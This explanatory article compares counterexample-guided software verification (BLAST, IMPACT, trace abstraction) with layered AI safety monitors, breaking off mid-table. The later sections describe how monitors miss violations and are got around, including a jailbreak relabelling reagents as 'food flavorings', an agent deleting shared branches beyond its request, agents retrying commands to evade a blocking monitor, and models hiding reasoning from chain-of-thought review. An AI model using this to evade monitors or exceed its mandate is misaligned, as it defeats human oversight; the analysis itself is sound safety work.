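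The scoring penalizes errors heavily. A tool gains 2 points for a correct pass and loses 32 for a wrong one, so one wrong pass cancels 16 correct ones. It gains 1 point for finding a real violation and loses 16 for a false alarm. The reward and the penalty are both twice as large for a pass as for an alarm, so the break-even accuracy is the same for both, about 94%. A tool that is right less often than that does better to give no answer.

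In many categories, a tool earns points for a pass only if it also supplies a "correctness witness", a file of facts that support its proof, and a separate program confirms the witness. Passes therefore get a second check like the one the basic CEGAR loop applies only to alarms. But the witness formats don't yet cover everything. For memory safety, for example, a tool gets full points for a correct pass without a witness.

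These error counts are low partly because of two features of the competition. First, tools can leave hard tasks unsolved. UAutomizer left about 19,100 unsolved, more than half of the total. Second, the tasks are public. Before the final evaluation, the organizers ran successive versions of the tools on them 7.5 million times, and the teams could inspect the results and fix their bugs. The same tools would probably make more mistakes on programs their developers had never seen.

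## Lazy abstraction, which adds detail only where it is needed

Each time the basic CEGAR loop removes a false alarm, it searches the whole abstract model again, including the parts where it had already found no error. This can waste a lot of work when checking software. Tools often build their abstractions from predicates, which are true-or-false statements about a program's variables, such as x = 0. One new predicate can double the number of abstract states at every point in the program, even if only one branch needs it. In 2002, Henzinger and colleagues proposed lazy abstraction, the method behind the BLAST tool. It adds a predicate only in the part of the search where the false alarm arose and keeps its results for the rest.

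### A first search that tracks only the lock

Their main example is a short program that must follow the same rule as the device drivers: never take a held lock or release a free one. Its main loop has four steps:

1. Take the lock and copy the value of `new` into `old`.
2. Either release the lock and add 1 to `new`, or do nothing.
3. If `new` and `old` differ, go back to step 1.
4. Otherwise, leave the loop and release the lock.

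The program obeys the rule because `new` and `old` show whether it released the lock in step 2. If it did, they differ, so the program goes back and takes the lock again. If it kept the lock, they are equal, so the program leaves the loop and releases the lock.

At first, BLAST tracks only whether the program holds the lock. It builds a search tree from the start of the program. Each node stands for a point in the program reached by a particular path. The node's label is a combination of predicates that over-approximates the states the program could be in at that point.

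One of the first paths takes the lock, releases it in step 2 and then leaves the loop. The real program can't leave the loop at that moment, because `new` and `old` differ. But the labels contain nothing about these variables, so the search allows the exit. Step 4 then releases a lock that the program doesn't hold, and BLAST raises an alarm.

To test the alarm, BLAST works backwards along the path from the error. At each node, it computes what must be true for the remaining steps to end in the error and compares this requirement with the node's label.

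| Point on the path | Label | Required to reach the error |
|---|---|---|
| A: before taking the lock | lock free | lock free and new + 1 = new |
| B: after taking it and copying `new` | lock held | lock held and new + 1 = old |
| C: after releasing it and adding 1 to `new` | lock free | lock free and new = old |
| D: after leaving the loop | lock free | lock free |

From the bottom row up, the requirement is compatible with each label until point A, where new + 1 = new can't be true. No real run can follow this path from A to the error, so the alarm is false. Henzinger and colleagues call A the pivot node, the first node on the way back from the error whose label contradicts the requirement. If BLAST had reached the start of the program without finding a contradiction, the error would have been real.

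An automatic theorem prover looks for these contradictions, and its proof shows which facts produce them. Here the facts are that step 1 makes `old` equal to `new`, step 2 increases `new` by 1, and leaving the loop requires the two to be equal. BLAST extracts the predicate `new = old` from this proof and tracks it from the pivot node on.

### The second search

BLAST searches again from A. At B, the program holds the lock and `new` = `old`. If it releases the lock and adds 1 to `new`, then at C the lock is free and `new` ≠ `old`. From there the program can't leave the loop and can only return to A with the lock free, so the false alarm is gone. BLAST doesn't need to search from A a second time, because the first visit already covered every state in which the lock is free.

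If the program keeps the lock in step 2, new = old still holds at C, so the program has to leave the loop, and it releases a lock it holds. The main loop is therefore free of errors.

The program can also run a different loop before it reaches A. This loop sets a variable called `got_lock` to 0, may then take the lock and add 1 to `got_lock`, and releases the lock if `got_lock` isn't 0. A search that tracks only the lock raises false alarms here too, such as a path where the program skips taking the lock and then releases it anyway. This time the false alarm yields the predicate `got_lock = 0`, which is enough to rule out every error in the earlier loop. The predicate `new = old` is irrelevant there, so BLAST never tracks it in that branch.

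Every pass through the earlier loop ends with the lock free. The program then reaches A in a state that BLAST has already checked, so BLAST doesn't search the main loop again. BLAST needed four predicates in total (lock free, lock held, new = old and got_lock = 0), but no node needed more than three. The basic CEGAR loop would have rebuilt its model with all four after the second alarm and then searched the main loop again.

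### When a node can be skipped

Without skipping nodes like the second visit to A, BLAST would follow the loop forever. *The software model checker BLAST* (Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues, 2007) gives the exact condition for skipping a node, which is that the node is covered. A node is covered if another node represents the same point in the program, with the same chain of function calls, and that other node's label allows every state that the covered node's label allows. Any run that can continue from the covered node can also continue from the other one, so a search from the other node will find any error that follows.

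A tree is complete when every path in it ends at a covered node, at a node whose label no state can satisfy, or at the end of the program. If a complete tree contains no error, the program has none, because every real run can be traced through the tree. At each step, the run's state satisfies the label of the node it has reached. When the run reaches a covered node, the trace continues from the covering node, whose label the state also satisfies. The run therefore stays within the tree however many times it goes round a loop, and never reaches an error.

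This argument holds only if one label contains the other. A monitor that skipped an exchange because it merely resembled earlier harmless ones would have no guarantee that the exchange was safe to skip.

A node can also stop being covered. When BLAST adds a predicate to a node, the node's label may allow fewer states than before. BLAST therefore reopens every node it marked as covered after processing the pivot. It may then have to search from some of these nodes, so refining one part of the tree can create work in another.

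A subtler danger is that the tool could miss an error if a covered node covers another. *Lazy Abstraction with Interpolants* (McMillan, 2006) forbids this and illustrates the problem with a small diagram. Suppose that node w covers node v, so the tool stops searching below v. Another node, y, is already in the tree below v, so it is covered too. Its label allows everything that a fourth node, x, allows. If y covered x, the tool would also stop searching below x. But the tool will never finish the search from y, because it relies on the matching node below w instead. That node's label may be narrower than y's and exclude some of the states at x, so no part of the search would deal with those states.

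### Results on six programs

Henzinger and colleagues tested BLAST on six programs, using an 800 MHz Pentium III with 256 MB of memory. Two were small examples, and the other four were Linux or Windows drivers, one of them simplified. The reported times exclude parsing, the step in which the tool reads the program text.

| Program | Lines | Predicates in total | Most at one node | Prover calls | Answered from cache | Seconds |
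|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| driver.c | 95 | 3 | 3 | 260 | 165 | 0.08 |
| funlock.c (the locking example) | 40 | 4 | 3 | 340 | 182 | 0.14 |
| read.c | 370 | 28 | 18 | 5,643 | 2,862 | 4.42 |
| floppy.c | 6,473 | 5 | 5 | 4,137 | 3,759 | 2.05 |
| qpmouse.c | 400 | 3 | 3 | 3,117 | 2,925 | 0.74 |
| ll_rw_block.c | 1,281 | 9 | 7 | 10,143 | 9,483 | 5.82 |

The length of a program was a poor guide to how long BLAST took to check it. The floppy-disk driver, floppy.c, is about 17 times as long as read.c, but BLAST checked it in less than half the time because the locking rule needed only five predicates. In read.c, the property depended on two separate branches that needed different predicates. Lazy abstraction is best suited to this case, and no node had more than 18 of the 28 predicates. In the worst case, 28 predicates allow 2^28 combinations at each point in the program, 1,024 times as many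 as 18 allow.

Even 18 predicates allow 262,144 combinations, and BLAST doesn't list them all. After each step of the program, it uses the prover to check, one predicate at a time, whether each must now be true or must now be false. If neither is certain, it leaves that predicate out of the label. The number of checks grows in proportion to the number of predicates instead of exponentially. The label loses some information about how the predicates depend on one another, but it remains an over-approximation. In these tests it was precise enough to prove every property, and computing it took much less time than an exact calculation.

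On its first run on ll_rw_block.c, BLAST reported an error on a path where the driver called `BUG()`, a macro that crashes the system. BLAST had no model of the crash, so it analyzed the path as if the driver kept running and released the same lock twice. Henzinger and colleagues changed the locking rule so that it applied only when no system bug occurred, and the driver then passed. The fault was in the description of the system, so adding predicates would not have fixed it.

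This test is too small to show how much time lazy abstraction saves. Henzinger and colleagues did not run the basic loop on the same programs for comparison, and they acknowledge that the experiment is not a complete validation. In three of the six programs, some node needed every predicate, so adding detail locally could save little. BLAST also ended up proving the property in all six, so the table doesn't show how quickly it finds real bugs. The results show that the method works on real driver code and a handful of predicates can be enough for a program of several thousand lines.

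### Interpolants, which show where a fact is needed

The 2002 version of BLAST added a new predicate everywhere in the tree below the pivot. *Abstractions from proofs* (Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues, 2004) used Craig interpolation, a result from logic, to work out which predicates each point in the program needs.

If an impossible path to an error is cut in two, the facts about the first part contradict the facts about the second. An interpolant is a statement that follows from the first part, contradicts the second part, and mentions only variables that occur in both. It summarizes what the tool has to track at the cut to rule out the path.

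In the false alarm from the locking program, suppose the cut is at point B. Writing new′ for the value of `new` after step 2, the facts that matter are:

- before the cut: old = new
- after the cut: new′ = new + 1 and new′ = old.

The statement `old = new` is an interpolant. It follows from the first part, and it contradicts the second part, since together they give `new + 1 = new`. It uses only `old` and `new`, which appear in both parts.

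The tool can make a cut at every point on the path. At A the interpolant is "true", because no fact about the earlier steps is needed. At B it is new = old, at C it is new ≠ old, and at D it is "false", which means the path can't reach D. Each interpolant follows from the previous one and the step between them. To rule out this path, the tool therefore needs to track whether new = old only at B and C.

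With interpolants, BLAST handled C programs of more than 130,000 lines, which Henzinger and colleagues say was impossible for approaches that tracked more detail. But the line count may exaggerate the achievement. McMillan reused test drivers from the 2004 paper, and the longest had 138,000 lines of source text but 8,800 after translation into a simpler form. McMillan considers the smaller figure a better measure of size because the source contains a lot of white space and redundant declarations.

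McMillan's own tool, IMPACT, uses the interpolants themselves as labels. BLAST takes only the predicates from them and then computes which of these hold at each node. In the worst case, computing the exact labels after one step takes a number of prover calls that grows exponentially with the number of predicates, and even approximating them took most of BLAST's time. IMPACT needs one call for each error node it reaches and one for each covering test. Its labels are only as strong as needed to rule out the errors found so far.

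McMillan compared the two tools on six Windows drivers, using a 3 GHz Xeon processor. After McMillan submitted the paper, BLAST developer Ranjit Jhala improved BLAST, and McMillan added a second comparison. Lines are counted after translation.

| Driver | Lines | BLAST, seconds | Revised BLAST, seconds | IMPACT, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kbfiltr | 2,300 | 26.3 | 11.9 | 3.15 |
| diskperf | 3,900 | 102 | 117 | 20.0 |
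| cdaudio | 6,300 | 310 | 202 | 19.1 |
| floppy | 8,700 | 455 | 164 | 17.8 |
| parclass | 8,800 | 5,511 | 463 | 26.2 |
| parport | 13,000 | 8,084 | 324 | 37.1 |

IMPACT was between 5 and 218 times as fast as the original BLAST, but only about 4 to 18 times as fast as the revised one. All six drivers were correct. McMillan also inserted three errors into each, and IMPACT found all 18, each within a few seconds. Both tools used the same prover to find their interpolants, but different people wrote the rest of the code, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

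The revised BLAST is less lazy. It gives each new node all the predicates that earlier false alarms produced for the same point in the program, even if the current path hasn't been shown to need them. If there are none, the node takes its parent's predicates. This greatly reduced the number of refinements. It also let BLAST drop an option that gave each node every predicate from the same function, so each node had fewer predicates to track. On parport, total time fell by a factor of 25, but on diskperf it rose slightly.

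Adding detail only where an alarm has shown it is needed can therefore take more work than it saves, because the tool may have to derive the same fact again on every path. On most of these drivers, BLAST did best with an intermediate setting that shared predicates among all visits to one point but not across a whole function. Anyone who adds detail to an AI monitor after a false alarm also has to decide how widely to apply it.

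### Ruling out many paths with one alarm

*Refinement of Trace Abstraction* (Heizmann, Hoenicke and Podelski, 2009) introduced a method that collects sets of paths no real run can follow, instead of building up a description of the program's states. The method stops when these sets together include every path to an error.

Their example is a program that sets x and y to 0 and then adds 1 to x any number of times. At the end, it checks that neither variable is −1. Suppose the first alarm is a path that sets both variables to 0, adds 1 to x once and then fails the check on y. The path is impossible because y is still 0. Ruling out only this path would achieve very little, because similar paths add 1 to x twice, three times and so on without limit.

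The method uses interpolants to generalize. The path is impossible because y = 0 after the second statement, and adding 1 to x any number of times doesn't change that. The tool uses this reason to build a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a sequence of statements and either accepts or rejects it. The automaton accepts every path that is impossible for the same reason, so the tool can rule out infinitely many paths after a single alarm.

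The second alarm is a path that fails the check on x. The tool can't ignore the additions here, because they change x. But x ≥ 0 holds at the start and after each addition of 1, so x can never be −1. This gives a second automaton. Every path to an error fails either the check on x or the check on y, so the two automata include all such paths, and the program is correct.

Heizmann and colleagues prove that this reasoning is sound for any program. If each automaton accepts only impossible paths, and together they accept every path to an error, then no run can reach an error. An impossible path stays impossible, so the tool never has to withdraw an automaton, whereas lazy abstraction may have to reopen a covered node.

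Once the theorem prover has shown why a path cannot run and the tool has built the automaton, the tool can check whether any path to an error remains by a calculation on graphs, without the prover. Heizmann and colleagues also suggest storing the automata in a database for use on other programs. Reuse is possible because whether a sequence of statements can run depends only on what the statements do.

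### Which tools use these methods now

UAutomizer is based on trace abstraction and has ranked first overall in the software verification competition every year since 2023. Its developer, the Ultimate project, lists the 2009 paper among the tool's foundations.

CPAchecker offers several of the methods. *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (Baier, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) lists predicate abstraction and the IMPACT algorithm among the tool's main techniques. CPAchecker has helped find more than 240 bugs in Linux device drivers, and in 2026 it took first place in SV-COMP's category for checking that programs never reach an error.

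CPAchecker also has a remedy for a weakness of search trees. *Software Model Checking via Large-Block Encoding* (Beyer, Cimatti and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a program that makes three independent yes-or-no choices and later checks the result of each. The tree needs a separate path for each of the eight combinations, and with 20 choices it would need more than a million. Covering doesn't help, because the tool has to record how each choice turned out, so no label contains another. The paper's solution is to treat a whole loop-free stretch of program as a single step, described by one large formula. This reduces the example to a single path, and the prover solves a few hard problems instead of many easy ones.

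CPAchecker is also more cautious than the 2002 version of BLAST about external functions whose code is missing. According to Baier and colleagues, it generally over-approximates what those functions might do.

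## How layered monitors of AI models work today

A layered AI monitor needs a rule for choosing which exchanges to send to the expensive check. The first check usually gives each exchange a score, perhaps 0.03 for a question about cooking and 0.9 for one that looks like a request for a weapon. The operator then sets the rule by choosing one or two score thresholds.

### One threshold or two

With one threshold, the monitor escalates everything that isn't clearly safe. If the threshold is 0.2, an exchange that scores 0.1 passes, while exchanges that score 0.5 and 0.95 both go to the second check.

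With two thresholds, say 0.2 and 0.9, the monitor escalates only exchanges that score between them, where the first check is inconclusive. The exchange that scores 0.5 still goes to the second check, but the monitor immediately flags the one that scores 0.95. CEGAR is closer to the one-threshold rule, because it replays every counterexample before reporting it. Under either rule, a violation that scores below 0.2 never reaches the second check.

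The upper threshold saves little work when violations are rare. Suppose 50,000 of a million exchanges score above 0.2, and 500 of those score above 0.9. Flagging the 500 without a second check reduces the second check's work by 1%, but every false alarm among them becomes a refusal, because no second check can correct it. Two thresholds make more sense if a large share of cases is clearly bad, or if the first check is about as accurate as the second.

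Anthropic's defence against requests for help with weapons and its check on coding agents each use a single threshold, as does OpenAI's biology monitor. The designs with two thresholds come from research papers. Kramár and colleagues, Oldfield and colleagues, and McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*) each tested one.

### Anthropic's probe and classifier

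Cunningham and colleagues' final design guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its first check is a linear probe, which multiplies each of the model's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. The probe does this for every token (a word or part of a word) as the model writes. A running average smooths the scores, so one odd token is unlikely to set off an alarm.

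Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

Training such a probe is difficult because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to judge an exchange that is still in progress. Two exchanges may open with the same harmless paragraph, but only one may turn harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe to rate the shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead give the most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. This weighting lets the probe treat the opening as harmless without a penalty, but heavily penalizes a confident false alarm.

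Researchers tested probes on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get around the model's safeguards. They set each probe's threshold to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The best probe let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed, nearly matching a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifier did.

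When the probe's score passes the threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5, which reads the prompt and the reply together. Anthropic's previous system judged them separately, and attackers exploited this by having the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the reply looked harmless by itself.

The second check doesn't decide alone. The system combines both scores:

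final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

These scores are logits, which are positive when a check's estimated probability of harm is above 50% and negative when it is below. Suppose the system refuses whenever the final score is above 0. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, and the exchange passes. If the probe gives 6 and the classifier score stays at −4, the final score is 3.3 − 1.8 = 1.5, and the system refuses. A high enough probe score can therefore override the classifier's, whereas in CEGAR the replay alone determines whether an alarm is real.

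The system combines the scores because the two checks tend to make different mistakes. On the attack data, the Haiku classifier's scores agreed less with the probe's than with those of another language-model classifier. Together, the probe and the Haiku classifier let fewer attacks through than either did alone. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for this comparison on the same data they used to measure the result, so the gain may be somewhat overstated.

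From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the system as a shadow deployment, scoring live traffic without affecting users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05%, or about one exchange for every 110 escalated.

The paper compares four designs:

| Design | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
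| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final design uses about 43 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but layering accounts for only part of this reduction. Cunningham and colleagues report that updating the larger classifier alone cut its compute by a factor of three. Running the updated version on all traffic would take about 50 units of compute on the table's scale, so adding the probe in front cut compute by a further factor of about 14.

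The refusal rate is less impressive than the paper's main comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its first classifiers. But in their own table, the older design has a rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs have lower rates than the final one.

Anthropic paid people, known as red-teamers, to attack the system and find vulnerabilities. They had to find a single method that would extract detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. A method counted as a serious vulnerability if it worked on more than five questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. After an estimated 1,736 hours, the red-teamers had found one serious vulnerability in the final design and no method that worked on all eight questions.

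This is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but weak evidence that it is harder to break than the two designs before it. If the final design were exactly as vulnerable as the two-classifier design, red-teamers would find 1.7 serious vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 48% of the time. The sharp fall in cost is much better established than any gain in security over the two-classifier design.

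### OpenAI's biology monitor

The first check in Anthropic's system looks for harm, but OpenAI's checks only whether content is related to biology. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes this check as a fast classifier. Content it flags goes to a reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem before answering.

The reasoning model sorts the content into categories that OpenAI drew up with biosecurity experts. One covers help with biological weapons, which has hardly any legitimate use. Another covers practical help with making or modifying organisms that can replicate, which could be used for vaccine research or an attack. General scientific explanations fall into a low-risk category. The system then blocks any content it classifies as unsafe to show.

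Both checks run on all the agent's traffic. In each turn of a conversation, they cover the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answer. OpenAI also scans conversations for users who seem to be trying to create a biological threat. Automated systems and human experts review these cases, and OpenAI can ban the user or, in extreme cases, notify the police.

OpenAI published separate test results for the two checks. Precision is the share of a check's alarms that are correct.

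| Check | What it had to recognize | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Biology, in a sample resembling live traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning model | Dangerous biology, in deliberately hard cases | 83.8% | 64.7% |

We can't reliably estimate how much dangerous content the whole system catches by multiplying the two recall figures, which gives about 80%. The 96% is the share of all biology content that the classifier recognizes, and OpenAI doesn't give a separate figure for dangerous biology. The classifier might do better on explicit questions about weapons and worse on disguised ones. The 83.8% comes from a test that included attacks an earlier version of the monitor had missed, so the monitor's recall on more typical dangerous content is probably higher.

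The precision figures are also hard to compare with Anthropic's refusal rate. About a quarter of what the topic classifier escalates has nothing to do with biology, and much of the rest must be ordinary schoolwork or research. These needless escalations only add to the computing bill, whereas a false alarm from the reasoning model blocks a legitimate answer. OpenAI says it accepted more false alarms of this second kind to catch more dangerous content.

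A topic filter has two advantages. People can usually agree on whether a text is about biology, so topic labels are easier to produce than harm labels, and OpenAI generated them automatically for this test. The filter also doesn't depend on recognizing a particular attack method. The disadvantage is that the share of traffic it escalates can't fall much below the share that concerns the topic. This may be acceptable for biology, but a filter for programming would send a large part of a coding agent's work to the second check.

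Outside testers found weaknesses in the combined safeguards before launch. The UK government's AI Security Institute had unusual access, including to the reasoning model's chain of thought. Over four rounds of testing, it found seven universal attacks, which OpenAI reproduced in early versions of the agent and then patched. OpenAI still used this two-tier arrangement for GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

### Cascades that escalate only the uncertain cases

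At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues ran experiments on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, which can look very similar to requests for help with defending a network. They used a probe that reads the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model processes a prompt and gives the prompt a score. The system passes prompts that score below a lower threshold and flags those that score above an upper one. If the score falls between the two, a second copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the prompt, and that classification is final.

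Long prompts are a problem for this kind of probe. If the probe averages its scores over the whole text, a harmful 20-token passage in a 20,000-token prompt contributes only a thousandth of the scores. Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe averages over windows of 10 tokens and takes the highest average. This let them train on short prompts and still catch attacks in long ones. Training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much for similar results.

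The probe and the language model worked best together when about 8% of prompts went to the language model. At that setting, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. By the cost formula, it costs about a twelfth as much as running the language model on every prompt. Kramár and colleagues also report a 50-fold saving, presumably from a setting that sends fewer prompts to the language model. Their measure of error gives false alarms the most weight, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean few misses.

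Google has deployed probes against cyberattacks in Gemini, but the figures for the combined system come from test data and don't show how many real users' prompts it would escalate or refuse.

McKenzie and colleagues built a probe that detects "high-stakes" interactions, a broader category than violations. In these interactions, the model's output could have serious consequences, as when a user asks for medical advice. The probe reads one middle layer of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They trained it on examples written by another language model and tested it on six datasets, most of them natural, including doctors' notes and conversations about mental health.

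When set to flag 1% of low-stakes cases, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language model caught 55%. Neither would be good enough to refuse requests on its own. But the probe used around a million times less compute than some of the language models it matched. It also caught a much larger share of high-stakes cases when set to flag 20–40% of low-stakes ones, a rate that is often acceptable for a first check.

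McKenzie and colleagues combined a probe with a language model. Their system ranked all cases by probe score and sent a fixed share around the median to the language model. A 10% share, for example, covers the cases between the 45th and 55th percentiles. The system averaged the two scores for these cases and kept the probe's score for the rest. For a given computing budget, this did better than either method alone. Even a language model that was less accurate than the probe improved the result, which suggests that the two made different mistakes.

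This rule works because exactly half the cases in the test data are high-stakes, so the median falls near the boundary between the two groups. In live traffic, the median could be far from that boundary. If only 1% of exchanges were high-stakes, a good probe would rank most of them in the top few percent, and nearly all the cases the language model reviewed around the median would be routine. An operator would have to move the window close to the top of the ranking and set its limits from past traffic, since live exchanges arrive one at a time.

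Oldfield and colleagues put both checks into a single probe. A linear probe adds up weighted activations, while theirs can also add terms that multiply activations together, first in pairs and then in larger groups. They trained it to give a usable answer after each stage. If the simple terms give a clear answer in either direction, the calculation stops, and only ambiguous inputs go on to the terms that need more computation. On two large safety datasets and with four models of up to 30 billion parameters, the probe matched or outperformed ordinary neural-network probes of the same size. All the stages use the same activations, though, so the later ones don't add the independent assessment of the text that a separate language model provides.

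### Checking what an agent does

Monitors for agents have to judge actions, and an action can be harmful even if the user's request was innocent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example from the company's records. A user asked the coding agent Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (old versions of some code), and the agent tried to delete branches on a shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

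Claude Code normally asks the user to approve certain actions. In auto mode, a monitor decides instead. Fixed rules first let through actions that can do little damage, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks all other actions before they run.

The same model performs both stages of this check. In the first, it must immediately answer yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it answers yes, it receives the same material in the second stage with instructions to reason carefully before deciding. The system can reuse most of the computation from the first stage, since only the final instruction changes.

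At both stages, the monitor receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't persuade the monitor to approve a bad action. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, which may contain instructions planted by an attacker. Without this material, the monitor can't tell whether the agent found a file's name in a reliable source or made it up, but adding it made the monitor less accurate in Anthropic's tests.

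Anthropic published error rates for each stage:

| Test set | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions: harmless ones blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that overstepped the user's request: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also wrongly cleared about one in nine of the dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. The sample included only 52 dangerous actions, so the overall miss rate of 17% could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

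When the monitor blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent, and the agent can look for a safer way to do the task. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one extra attempt. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system stops and prompts the user.

Whether a miss rate of 17% is acceptable depends on how carefully users would check the actions themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command, while auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers became less careful over time, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session but about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests.

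The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, so engineers might pay more attention to their own code. But users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests in practice, and many have told it to stop asking. Auto mode is probably safer than habitual approval. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

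Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar feature called Auto-review. Commands that stay inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, don't need review. A second model checks certain commands that would run outside the sandbox and can block them. The company Trajectory Labs tested how well this protects against instructions hidden in web pages and other outside content. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time without Auto-review and just under 6% of the time with it.

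Anthropic commissioned this test, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. None of the 720 attacks on each of three Claude models succeeded in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded even without auto mode, so that result is due almost entirely to the models rather than the monitor.

An agent may also try to get around a monitor that has blocked it. OpenAI tested this by starting agents just after Auto-review had refused a command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to evade the refusal in 5% of trials, mostly by retrying a similar command, and exploited gaps in a badly configured version of the monitor in 0.3% of trials. GPT-6 Astra did neither.

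### Monitors that report to people

Some monitors don't settle cases automatically, either because they can't or because their operators don't want them to. Anthropic has added one that instructs the monitored model to assess the conversation after it replies. Claude states whether it refused, whether the request may be harmful and what kind of harm it involves, and gives the conversation a priority for human review. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and needs to write only a few more words.

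*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) compared these reports with a stronger classifier's results. At a false alarm rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that the classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement between two AI systems, so a violation that both overlooked doesn't count as a miss.

A 1% false alarm rate still produces 10,000 alarms per million harmless conversations, so reviewers need the priorities to decide what to read first. The method is also vulnerable because an attack that gets the model to help might also get it to report nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues use it alongside other monitors and say it has revealed large-scale misuse that the others missed.

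For work inside the company, OpenAI monitors everything GPT-6 Astra does with tools for misaligned actions. The system pages staff, who can stop the work if necessary. A person takes the place of the second check, and the automated monitor has to be selective enough not to overwhelm the people on call. OpenAI based its monitoring of outside customers' use on this system, and said before the launch that its monitoring could stop potentially unauthorized activity.

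The number of alarms from such a monitor is hard to interpret. In an OpenAI simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, a review of each model's chain of thought produced about half as many serious flags for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating information in its chain of thought, so some of the decline may reflect missing evidence rather than better behavior. Astra did also behave better in several tests that measured its actions directly.

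Anthropic has the same concern about its own models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes it more urgent to monitor activations, which contain information the model may never put into words. A probe reduces activations to a score for one kind of content, while newer tools translate them into text that a person or another model can read. Anthropic already bases some production monitors on such tools, but Lindsey considers them too unreliable to be a primary line of defence.

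## Violations that the first check misses

The service in the earlier example handles a million exchanges a day, 100 of them violations, and escalates 50,000. If its first check has a recall of 95% and its second check flags 90% of the violations that reach it, the first check escalates 95 violations and the second flags 0.90 × 95 = 85.5 of them. Of the 14.5 that get through, the second check wrongly clears 9.5. The other 5 never reach it because the first check misses them.

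The 5 violations that the first check misses are much harder to find afterwards than the 9.5 whose alarms were cleared. Those 9.5 are among roughly 49,900 cleared alarms, or about one in 5,250. The 5 are among 950,000 passed exchanges, or one in 190,000. Someone rereading cases at random would find violations about 36 times as often among the cleared alarms as among the passed exchanges.

### Why the soundness theorem doesn't help

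CEGAR needs no such rereading, because a theorem guarantees that the system satisfies the property whenever the check passes. The theorem requires an exact description of the system, a property with a definite answer in every state, and an abstraction that covers all of the system's behaviour.

A CEGAR tool computes its abstract model from the program text. A developer has every weight of its own model, and a linear probe is a short formula, but developers train the probe on examples instead of deriving it from the model. Its scores therefore tend to reflect how often violations occur among similar exchanges. Suppose 1,000 exchanges look alike to the probe and one of them is a violation. Under CEGAR's existential rule, that one case would make the whole group suspect. A probe whose scores match the true frequencies gives each exchange a score of 0.001, so with a threshold of 0.2 all 1,000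 pass.

The property is often poorly defined too. A request to look for security flaws in some code may come from the code's owner or from an intruder, and a check that reads only the words can't distinguish the two if the wording is identical. When Kramár and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on harmless security questions that resemble attacks, it wrongly flagged 14% of the short ones and 20% of those that developed over several turns. They also suspect that wrong labels in their test data account for some of the errors they measured, so a recall figure depends partly on who labelled the data.

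Coverage is the worst problem. The same experiments give miss rates for five kinds of cyberattack prompt. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

| Kind of attack prompt | Simple linear probe | Preferred probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
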